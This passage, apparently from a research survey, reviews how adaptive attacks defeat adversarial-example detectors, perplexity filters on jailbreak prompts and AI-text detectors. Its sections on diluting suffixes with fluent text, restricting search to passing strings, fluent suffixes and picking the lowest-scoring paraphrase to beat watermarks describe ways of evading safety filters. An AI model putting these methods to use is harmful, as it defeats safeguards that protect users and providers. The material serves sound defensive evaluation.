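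One of the thirteen was a threshold detector called The Odds are Odd. It adds random noise to an image, measures how far the classifier's preference for its chosen label shifts, and rejects the image if the shift exceeds a limit set for a chosen false positive rate. Its developers reported that it detected 71% of attacks. Standard attacks stand out on this score for one of two reasons. Some stop as soon as the label changes, so a little noise changes it back. Others make the classifier abnormally confident, and noise then reduces that confidence by an abnormal amount.

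Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that made the classifier's raw outputs match those for an ordinary image of another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks. Once the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none, though it flagged some ordinary images by mistake. The same approach threatens any score computed from features the attacker can match, because an input with the same features as an ordinary one gets the same score.

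Some of the thirteen defences kept part of their strength. One used detectors trained on adversarial images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to resist their attacks. Its developers had tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the detectors, although only the score for the predicted class mattered. At a false positive rate of 5%, a more focused attack cut the share of images handled correctly by the better of two versions from 55% to 37%.

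Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, gave a general explanation for such failures. An attack on a detector must make the classifier mislabel the image and keep the detector from flagging it. Attackers usually combine these two conditions into one objective, and the search may then use all its allowed changes on evading the detector while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. Their attack optimizes only for whichever condition the image does not yet meet. They ran it against four detectors that nobody had broken, changing each pixel by at most 1% of its range.

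| Detector | Attack success in original tests | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% |

The last column uses a threshold so strict that the detector rejects half of ordinary images. Even then, the attack succeeded between 44% and 93% of the time. The steganalysis result comes from a simplified re-implementation of that detector, so it is weaker evidence about the original.

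*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for developers to check whether an attack is strong enough to be worth reporting. They first alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial image certainly exists within the permitted distance, then run the attack to see whether it finds one. If it doesn't, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence works. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

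An attack on a detector needs a second check, because it can pass the first without accounting for the detector if the detector rarely flags anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore reverse the goal and use the attack to search for an image that the detector flags. An attack that can change the detector's verdict in both directions at least takes the detector into account.

An adaptive test can also go out of date. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that if developers change a defence after testing it, they need a new attack that takes the change into account. Developers who move the threshold t or replace the scoring model therefore need to test again.

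*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting the whole curve of detections against false alarms for defences that abstain. It also sets two conditions for anything a defender keeps secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. A hidden threshold is easy to replace, but it can be extracted through queries. The guide also shows how easily random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

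Adaptive attacks depend less on human design now than in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues insisted that people must design them by hand for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well language models break image defences without human help, and AI coding assistants have already written tailored attacks on prompt-injection filters. Defenders have also used stronger attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector against an attacker that keeps adapting to it, so both improve.

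### Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Repeated breaks show that particular detectors failed, but not whether a better one could be built. Tramèr (2022) addressed that question with a proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

The proof concerns a classifier that can also reject an image. It is a robust detector at distance ε for an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The requirement to label x itself rules out a system that rejects everything. A robust classifier has no reject option, so it must label every image within its distance correctly. By the theorem, anyone with a robust detector at distance ε can build a robust classifier at distance ε/2 with an error rate no higher than the detector's.

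The construction is short. Suppose the attacker submits x̂, which lies within ε/2 of an original x.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted the image, so the image's label must be correct.

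Error-correcting codes work by the same logic. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the result is not a valid message (011, for example), so the receiver knows that an error occurred. If noise flips only one digit, the receiver can also recover the original by choosing the nearer valid message. Adversarial changes correspond to the noise, and a detector rejects an altered input as the receiver would reject an invalid message.

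The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, because step 2 searches an enormous space of images. The theorem therefore allows for a practical detector where no practical classifier exists, and Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out. But the construction needs no extra training data, and the available evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If so, a claim of strong detection at ε deserves as much suspicion as a claim of strong classification at ε/2.

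Tramèr used this theorem to audit fourteen published detectors. The developers of one CIFAR-10 detector reported that it mislabelled 5% of ordinary images, wrongly rejected up to 20%, and missed up to 19% of attacks within an L2 distance of 4. Even if none of those errors overlap, the detector handles at least 56% of images correctly under attack. By the theorem, it could be turned into a classifier that is right on 56% of images at distance 2, whereas the best classifier then known was right on 10%.

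Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than the best in existence, though none of their developers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Feinman's detector was narrowly among the twelve, with an implied 43% against a best known 36%. In one case, the permitted change on MNIST was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often have replaced the image with a genuine picture of another digit.

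A detector that passes the audit may still be worthless. *The Odds are Odd* passed because its claim implied a classifier with 66% accuracy, below the best known accuracy of 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The audit catches only claims that imply an implausibly accurate classifier, so it can miss false claims that imply a less accurate one.

The theorem fits the results best for certified defences, whose accuracy is mathematically guaranteed. One certified classifier is right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieves 37% at 8/255. With current methods, the option to reject inputs seems to double the size of the change a defence can withstand, with little other benefit.

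### From pixels to prompts

The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including some for text, such as edit distance, the number of single-word changes needed to turn one text into another. But a small change preserves meaning less reliably in text than in images. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel shifts by 8/255, whereas changing one word can turn praise for a film into criticism. Conversely, an attacker can replace every word of a request and still ask for the same thing.

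In *Position*, an essay on the state of research into attacks on language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to a deeper difference. Image researchers needed to limit how far an attacker could change an image because what counts as an error depends on the original. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and gets the label "dog", the classifier has made no error. A jailbreak has no such original. The attacker wants a harmful answer, which the model should never give, and may use any text that produces one. Without a radius ε, the theorem implies nothing about how good a prompt filter can be.

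The construction also depends on inputs sharing a small set of labels. When the image classifier cannot accept x̂, it returns the label of a neighbouring image. A chatbot that returned the answer to a neighbouring prompt would be answering a different question.

Defenders are worse off with prompts than with images, because an attacker writing a prompt does not have to stay within a set distance of an original. The two detectors by Feinman and colleagues forced attackers to make larger and sometimes visible changes to the picture. Nobody compares a prompt with the version its author might otherwise have written, so a filter that only forces the attacker to write something different hinders the attacker very little. The case for thresholds then depends on its second premise, that the changes needed to lower the score will spoil the attack. The attacker can change the prompt as much as they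 like, provided the attack still works.

Discrete tokens help the defender somewhat. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and follow the gradient, but can't change the word "cat" by a tiny amount. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that people found the strongest attacks. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a text filter than for an image model. Automated attacks have since improved, as the searches by Davies and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues showed.

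Measurement is also harder for language models. A program can check whether a classifier labelled an image "dog", but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, and researchers often use another language model to decide. A defence whose output filter resembles that model can get a nearly perfect score even if it is ineffective on the cases the model gets wrong.

Some researchers think language models are easier to defend than image classifiers. An image classifier must accept real pictures of guacamole and reject pictures of cats altered to pass as guacamole, whereas a chatbot need only avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of individually harmless answers. They are also wary of detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity, because similar detectors for images stopped working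 once someone attacked them.

The lessons from image research that carry over best to language models are about evidence. A score can separate known attacks from ordinary inputs only because of how people happened to make those attacks, as with the MNIST borders, and the gibberish in early automated attacks on language models may be a similar case. In both text and images, detection rates on fixed attacks are little guide to detection rates on adaptive ones, and an adaptive test is more informative when its attack is stronger. Unlike these lessons, the factor of two depends on pixels and a distance, so it can't be used to estimate how much abstention adds to a language model's defences.

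Recent theory suggests that defenders may be wrong to look to abstention for an advantage. When a model chooses from a short list of labels, detecting an error and correcting it are equivalent tasks. But generative tasks allow many valid answers to an input, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a proof that for some of these tasks, recognising an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to produce a good answer anyway.

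Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who does further computation after seeing the attacker's inputs. Both flag suspicious inputs using a rule fixed before the attack. Gluch and colleagues prove that, on certain generative tasks, the second defender can withstand attackers that defeat every defender of the first kind with the same training budget. Because the flagging rule is fixed in both cases, the gain comes from computing the answers afresh. The proof uses tasks built for the purpose and relies on strong cryptographic assumptions, so it shows that the gain is possible in principle but doesn't measure how much extra computation would help a chatbot.

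## Perplexity and likelihood thresholds on prompts

Researchers have tested perplexity filters on prompts more thoroughly than any other fixed threshold for language models. They first proposed these filters in 2023 against one attack, whose text was so unlike ordinary language that almost any perplexity filter would catch it.

### Why the first automated jailbreaks were gibberish

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, adds a string of about 20 tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. A program repeatedly changes tokens in the suffix and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, regardless of whether the suffix is readable.

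Without such a reward, the search almost always ends in gibberish, because nearly all possible strings are gibberish. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary prose leaves about 20 reasonable choices for each token, only about 10²⁶ of those strings read as prose.

Random tokens also have very high perplexity. Under any model, a token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has an average negative log-probability of at least ln 32,000, or about 10.4, so a long random string has a perplexity of roughly 32,000 or more. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measured perplexities of about 18,000, 30,000 and 689,000 for GCG suffixes built for three model families.

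For random strings, perplexity is the best score a defender could choose. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* points out that it is the optimal statistic for telling tokens drawn uniformly at random from text that a reference model wrote. For n tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between these two explanations is

log [ p(x) / V⁻ⁿ ] = n · ( log V − log PPL(x) )

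The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test with the same false positive rate catches more random strings than a threshold on this ratio. For strings of a given length, this is equivalent to a threshold on perplexity. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) also tried the test on 128 strings from a GCG-like search and found almost perfect separation from real user queries. The lemma's guarantee does not extend to attackers who write something other than random tokens.

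### The first perplexity filter

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used unmodified GCG to generate 1,407 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Every prompt whose suffix the search had changed scored above 200. A few prompts still had the search's starting string, a row of repeated punctuation marks, and scored below 18 because a repeated token is easy to predict.

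The comparison set contained about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations, reading questions, instructions and searches for code. Some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexities were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

Alon and Kamfonas chose their threshold to maximise the F₂ score,

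F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the share of attacks caught. The formula gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. The best threshold was 997, and a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% on the test set. Adding a second feature, the number of tokens, helped considerably. GCG prompts are fairly long because they attach a suffix to a complete request, so length separates them from short ordinary prompts with high perplexity. A classifier that used both features scored 94.2%.

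This classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were fluent and had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their proposal would not help against any attack whose text was as predictable as human writing.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, repeated the comparison with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The perplexity filter never fired in 3,000 records, though these cover only 100 distinct prompts across six models and five thresholds. The result also follows partly from their definitions, since they count a jailbreak as "semantic" only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range. Still, nobody had adapted these public prompts to the filter. The premise that bad inputs score differently from ordinary ones therefore holds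 for GCG but fails for many jailbreaks already in circulation.

### Adding perplexity to the attacker's objective

Jain and colleagues were the first to test whether GCG could adapt to perplexity filters. They set the threshold just high enough to pass plainly worded harmful requests. At most 1% of unadapted GCG prompts passed their whole-prompt filter on five models of about 7 billion parameters, and none passed their windowed filter.

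They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and changed the search objective to

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

The first term is low when the model is likely to begin the harmful answer, and the second is low when the suffix has low perplexity. The weight α sets the balance between them, from ordinary GCG at α = 0 to a search that optimizes only for fluency at α = 1. The researchers tried six weights and measured success on 100 harmful requests.

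With a small weight (α = 0.1), nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. Larger weights weakened the attack until it did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix. The search could not find strings that were both fluent and effective.

Changing the length of the suffix helped the attacker somewhat. With α = 0.1, suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for 5. They also passed the windowed filter more often, 32% of the time compared with 17% for 20 tokens and 27% for 5. Even at the best length, at most about a third of attacks could have both passed the filter and worked.

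Jain and colleagues concluded that evading a perplexity filter might be hard even for an attacker who knows everything about it. With image classifiers, by contrast, attackers can usually fool the classifier and evade a detector at the same time. Searching over text is much harder, and GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image. Jain and colleagues limited their conclusion to the search methods available at the time and left open whether better ones would change it.

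Caution was warranted because Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the dropout detector for images had also stalled while using a single weight to balance two goals. A differently built attack later succeeded.

The filter also blocked about one in ten ordinary instructions, so Jain and colleagues suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of refusing them, or using the perplexity score to help identify malicious users.

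### Diluting the average

An attacker can get past the plain filter without making the suffix more fluent, as Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) showed on an artificial task in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They trained three models never to write the word "purple", so there could be no dispute over what counted as a harmful answer. The training worked on ordinary questions, but when the attacker added GCG suffixes, it stopped the word at most 3.5% of the time.

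A perplexity filter modelled on Alon and Kamfonas's then blocked all of these attacks. Kim and colleagues responded by adding bland, fluent text to the prompt alongside the suffix.

| Model | Defence success, unadapted suffixes | Defence success, diluted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 24.2% |

Almost all the diluted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the ordinary questions. The remaining 24% on Llama 2 therefore probably failed because their suffixes did not work, rather than because the filter blocked them.

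The arithmetic is that of any average. Suppose the suffix has m tokens with an average negative log-probability of b, and the rest of the prompt has n tokens with an average of a. The average for the whole prompt is

(n·a + m·b) / (n + m)

which approaches a as n grows. Take a suffix of 20 tokens with b = 9 and ordinary text with a = 2. With a threshold of 50 on the perplexity, 54 ordinary tokens are enough to bring the prompt below the limit. A stricter threshold of 20 raises the number to 121. That costs the attacker another paragraph or so, whereas it costs honest users every legitimate prompt that scores between 20 and 50. Any threshold that lets ordinary text through leaves room for dilution, provided the prompt can be long enough.

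Kim and colleagues argue that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop their attack. Rejecting prompts with suspiciously low perplexity would catch the diluted prompts in their experiment, but an attacker could add less text to keep the perplexity in the middle of the ordinary range.

Repeating text also lowers its perplexity, as with the repeated punctuation marks that scored below 18. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studies documents planted where an AI system will retrieve them. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, 100 planted documents had an average perplexity of 154, against 47 for 100 clean documents from a finance collection. Repeating the planted content brought its perplexity into the range of fluent text. In *GhostPrompt* (2026), an attack on models that read both images and text, a perplexity filter flagged almost every prompt with a suffix until repetition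 lowered the average perplexity. The attack's success rate then recovered.

### Scoring short windows

The windowed filter prevents dilution, because ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt cannot offset a strange passage that fills a window of its own.

The way a filter divides the text affects the perplexity it measures for a suffix. Jain and colleagues cut each prompt into chunks of ten tokens. A suffix of 20 tokens always fills at least one whole chunk, but a suffix of 10 can straddle two. If five of its tokens fall in each, then with the same values of a and b as before, both chunks have an average of 5.5 and a perplexity of about 245. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by moving the window one token at a time, so that some window always covers the whole suffix. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*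 scores every token, using the surrounding tokens as context.

Shorter windows make false alarms more likely, because one unusual phrase is enough to flag a whole prompt. A prompt of 200 tokens contains 20 chunks. If each chunk of ordinary text independently exceeds the threshold with probability q, the filter flags the prompt with probability

1 − (1 − q)²⁰

To keep this below 1%, q has to be about 0.05%, so the developer must set the threshold where only one ordinary chunk in 2,000 exceeds it. Longer prompts will still trigger more false alarms than short ones.

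When Jain and colleagues switched from the plain to the windowed filter, the change in the share of ordinary prompts blocked depended on the scoring model. The share rose from 6% to 16% with Guanaco and fell from 4% to 2% with ChatGLM.

### Searching only among strings that pass

A windowed filter is harder to evade because every stretch of the prompt has to look plausible. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko and colleagues tested whether a better search could evade such a filter. They also meant their threat model to be a common standard for comparing attacks.

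Their filter does not use a neural network. It estimates the probability of each token from the one before it, using counts of how often pairs of tokens, called bigrams, occur in about a trillion tokens of text. The score of a window of eight tokens is

exp( −(1/8) · Σ log p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁) )

and the filter rejects a prompt if any window scores above t. Boreiko and colleagues set t so that 99.9% of real text passes. A filter of this kind gives the same score whatever model it protects, and a developer can look up which pairs of words caused an alarm. They criticise filters based on a language model for lacking both properties.

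The filter was effective against attacks that did not account for it, reducing the strongest attack's average success rate from 0.89 to 0.00. The researchers then adapted the attacks to treat the threshold as a hard limit, so that the search discarded any candidate the filter would reject and optimised only for success among the rest. The strongest adapted attack had an average success rate of 0.82.

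The adapted attack had the same success rate against filters like those of Jain and colleagues and Alon and Kamfonas, although the search needed more computation, so the simple bigram model does not explain the result. Attackers can get past such filters without fluent prose. Effective attacks relied on rare pairs of tokens, such as those typical of Reddit or computer code, and a filter that lets through 99.9% of real text has to accept many of those pairs.

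The unadapted test suggested that V(t), the highest success rate available to an attacker under the threshold, was near zero, but the adapted test showed that it was at least 0.82. Meeting the constraint lowered the attacker's success rate by only seven percentage points. This is strong evidence against the second premise, that an attacker cannot change the score without spoiling the attack.

### Why the three studies disagree

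The experiments with adapted attacks seem to contradict one another. One found that perplexity filters resist an informed attacker, and the other two found that they mostly do not.

| Study | Filter | How the attack adapted | Result without adaptation | Result with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Ten-token chunks, scored by a language model | Perplexity added to the objective | 0% passed the filter | At most 32% passed, with weaker attacks |
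| Kim and colleagues | Average over the whole prompt | Fluent text added | 0% attack success | 76% to 100% attack success |
| Boreiko and colleagues | Eight-token windows, scored by bigrams | Search limited to strings that pass | 0% attack success | 82% attack success |

Much of the difference between the first two results comes from the filters tested. Kim and colleagues attacked a filter that averages over the whole prompt, and Jain and colleagues also found that adapted prompts nearly always passed that kind of filter. Dilution alone should not help against a windowed filter, so the Purple Problem is not evidence that windowed filters fail.

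Jain and colleagues and Boreiko and colleagues both used short windows, so the search method matters more when comparing their results. A weighted objective makes the search keep lowering the perplexity of strings that would already pass, which weakens the attack. A hard limit avoids this because it treats all strings below the threshold alike. Bryniarski and colleagues had found the same problem with attacks on image detectors. Some of the difference may also come from strictness, since one filter blocked 9% of ordinary instructions and the other was set to block 0.1% of real text.

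The target models differed too. The earliest study used five models from 2023, some of which answered harmful requests without any attack, so adding a weak suffix could easily work less well than sending the request alone. In the Purple Problem, the attacker tries to extract one forbidden word, which is probably easier than extracting a long and accurate harmful answer. Its results are better evidence of whether attackers can evade the filter than of whether they can get harmful answers. Boreiko and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from models with safety training, so their result is the most relevant of the three to a real filter.

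### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Since 2025, researchers have published many attacks that produce low-perplexity text from the start. Mura and colleagues compared one of these, LatentBreak, with older attacks on 159 harmful requests. LatentBreak uses the model's internal activity to guide it in replacing words in the request with words of similar meaning, and it adds no suffix. The comparison used a filter that moved a ten-token window along the prompt, with a threshold that blocked 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts.

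The filter stopped nearly all the attacks that depend on suffixes. It also stopped AutoDAN, which evolves long, readable templates and was designed partly to evade perplexity filters. AutoDAN's success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 94% to zero. Its templates lowered the prompt's average perplexity but left short stretches where perplexity was high. PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to rewrite the request, did better but still lost most of their effectiveness. On Qwen 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 57% to 19% and TAP's fell from 70% to 20%.

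The filter lowered LatentBreak's success rate by only a few points on most models, for example from 75.5% to 71.1% on Mistral and from 28.3% to 23.9% on Llama 3 8B. But an attacker facing no filter would often have chosen a different attack. An estimate of the filter's effect should therefore compare the best attack available without it to the best one available with it.

| Target model | Best attack, no filter | Best attack, with filter |
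|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen 7B | 87% | 84% |

By this measure the filter made a real difference on the Llama models and almost none on Qwen 7B, which answered 43% of the harmful requests with no attack. A perplexity filter seems to help most when the model already resists plainly worded requests, because the attacker then depends more on strange text.

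These figures probably overstate the protection. LatentBreak does not try to minimise perplexity, and Mura and colleagues expect that adding a penalty for it would help the attack further. Unlike the attacks of Boreiko and colleagues, none of those in the comparison restricted their search to prompts under the filter's threshold. The threshold is also imprecise because it depends on only three prompts, half a percent of 600.

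LatentBreak requires access to the model's internals, but other attacks succeed with less access. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) describes an attack limited to 10 to 25 queries, whose success rate fell by less than three percentage points under a perplexity filter. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes another whose success rate was almost unchanged under such a filter. Both attacks produce fluent prompts, so neither needed to evade the filter deliberately.

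Even suffixes, the original target of perplexity filters, no longer have to be gibberish. Li and Liu build theirs from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Typical examples have a perplexity of 18 to 42 when measured alone, well within the range of ordinary text, although a few variants score in the hundreds or thousands. Finding eight such suffixes took about two minutes on one processor, while a single search with the original GCG took more than five hours.

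They tested these suffixes on 13 open models against a filter on the whole prompt, set to the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas had recommended. An attack counted as successful if any of its eight suffixes worked.

| Type of suffix | No filter | Perplexity filter | Filter on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Likely tokens | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

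The perplexity filter stopped almost all GCG attacks but barely affected the other two. Random characters got through because the threshold was so permissive. A representative random suffix had a perplexity of 871 even when scored alone. A stricter threshold would catch many of those, but not suffixes that score 20 or 30. Li and Liu suggest that a defender could score only the suffix so that the request doesn't dilute its perplexity. The defender would first have to work out where the suffix begins.

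The choice of scoring model made little difference to the fluent attack, which succeeded 76.4% of the time when GPT-2 supplied the perplexities. GCG's success rate rose to 13.9% with the same scoring model. A defender who tested only with GCG might therefore overestimate how much the choice of scoring model matters against fluent suffixes.

The effectiveness of these attacks varies by model. The same suffixes succeeded 5.4% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 4.0% for a simple baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. The search requires all of the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial providers do not usually reveal. The Haiku test involved no perplexity filter, so the obstacles were the model's own training and the limited access.

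### Reading the meaning of the answer

The last column of the table shows results for Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, which Li and Liu applied to the answers instead of the prompts. It blocked between 52% and 56% of answers for each of the three types of suffix, so the fluent suffixes lost the advantage they had against the perplexity filter. A harmful answer has the same meaning whether the prompt that produced it was fluent or garbled. The fluent attack still had the highest success rate, at 17.5%, because its eight suffixes tended to fail on different requests, giving it more chances to succeed on each one.

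*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack that rewrites its prompts using feedback from a judging model. On Qwen2.5 7B, with ten queries allowed, a perplexity filter did not reduce the attack's success rate. Llama Guard applied to the prompts cut the rate to 47%, while a filter on the answers cut the success rate of every attack in the comparison to between 1% and 4%. Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, as the misspelt film review in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* illustrates. The score of a filter that judges content is therefore more closely tied to what the defender wants to prevent.

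Filters on answers may still be vulnerable to adaptive attackers. *Diagnose Before You Refine* applied its filters only after the attack had chosen its final prompts, and Li and Liu searched for suffixes without taking Llama Guard into account. Both are static tests of the answer filter, and perplexity filters once looked nearly perfect in tests of this kind. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to change how the model words its answer.

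Adding the perplexity filter to Llama Guard helps only against some attacks. Li and Liu measured a success rate of at most 1.0% for GCG with both filters, compared with 8.5% with Llama Guard alone. For the fluent suffixes, adding the perplexity filter lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, to between 16.6% and 17.5%.

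## Paraphrase: changing the wording and keeping the meaning

Rewording a request while keeping its meaning can change its likelihood under a language model, but not the harm it can do, because that harm depends on the meaning. The same request can be worded in many ways, so an attacker who is refused can reword it and try again.

Write W(m) for the set of all wordings of a meaning m. A filter stops m altogether only if

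min s(x) over all x in W(m) > t

which means that even the lowest-scoring wording has to exceed the threshold. Suppose a service forbids advice on boiling eggs, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, and blocks any message that scores above 50. The scores here are invented.

| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| Egg boil method steps give | 310 |
| Kindly elucidate the procedure for boiling an egg | 140 |
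| Egg boiling: what are the steps? | 95 |
| Tell me how to boil an egg | 60 |
| How do I boil an egg? | 35 |

The filter blocks four of the five wordings, so a developer who tested it on them would report a detection rate of 80%. An attacker who can compute the scores sends the last wording and always gets through, and one who can't compute them can keep trying new wordings. Lowering t to 34 would block all five, but a sixth wording might score 30.

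A score is robust to paraphrase only to the extent that it stays the same when the wording changes. Perplexity varies considerably with wording, and rewording a question can also change the confidence a model states in its answer. Some rewordings are less useful to the attacker because they lose part of the meaning.

Detection of machine-written text gives a clearer measurement of this effect than perplexity filters on prompts, since most plainly worded harmful requests already pass those filters. The detector applies a threshold to likelihood, and the attacker wants to keep the content. Researchers can check both whether the text passes the threshold and whether its content is preserved.

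### DetectGPT and DIPPER

Language models tend to write text to which language models assign high probability. A simple detector therefore scores a passage by its average log-probability and flags it if the score is too high. An attacker trying to pass off machine text as human wants less predictable wording.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, improved on this by looking at the likelihood of nearby wordings too. Their program makes about 100 slightly altered copies of a passage x, replacing some 15% of the words in each, and computes

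d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x̃ stands for the altered copies. A passage that the model wrote usually sits near a peak of likelihood, so almost any change lowers its probability and d is large. For human writing, changes raise the probability about as often as they lower it, and d is close to zero. On news articles from five models, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the plain log-probability. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaces the altered copies with a calculation on each token's probability, which avoids scoring the passage again and again.

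DetectGPT works because rewording machine text lowers its likelihood. Paraphrasing the text beforehand weakens the detector, because the passage is then no longer at a likelihood peak.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of paraphrasing on detectors in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. They fixed every detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 1% and used DIPPER to paraphrase 300-token passages generated by GPT-2. The second column gives the share of paraphrases at least as close in meaning to the original as a typical human paraphrase, according to an automatic measure.

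| Rewording | Meaning kept | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.3% | 21.6% | 13.9% |
| About 20% of words | 99.2% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 9.1% |
| About 40% of words | 98.4% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| About 60% of words | 96.9% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| About 60%, reordered | 94.3% | 4.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% |

Even the lightest rewording removed more than half of DetectGPT's detections. The other two detectors caught fewer passages to begin with. DetectGPT was much weaker on passages from a larger model, OPT-13B, catching 14.3% before paraphrasing and 0.3% after paraphrasing at the heaviest setting.

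These attacks are static because Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each passage only once. They noted that trying several paraphrases to find one that passed would make the attack stronger, but they did not do this, so their figures describe a typical paraphrase rather than the lowest-scoring one.

### Choosing the lowest score

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested both repeated paraphrasing and choosing among paraphrases. A plain likelihood threshold caught 99.2% of news passages written by Llama 2 13B at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 65.2% after one paraphrase and 47.6% after five successive paraphrases. Most of the drop came from the first paraphrase, so repeated paraphrasing alone brings diminishing returns.

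Attackers lowered detection more by choosing among several paraphrases than by using just one. In a separate test on GPT-2 text, one paraphrase lowered the detection rate of a trained OpenAI classifier from 100% to about 92%. When the attacker could see the scores of ten paraphrases and keep the lowest-scoring one, the rate fell to 80%.

The gap was wider for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a provider creates by making its model favour tokens from a secret list. The score is the number of listed tokens, so it also depends on wording. Five successive rounds of paraphrase cut detection from 99.8% to below 20%. Choosing the lowest-scoring of the five versions cut it to 4.0%.

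Human raters judged that 70% of the DIPPER paraphrases in this study kept all the content or lost only minor factual details. That rate is good enough for spam, but a student or someone forging news reports might have to correct the other 30% by hand.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

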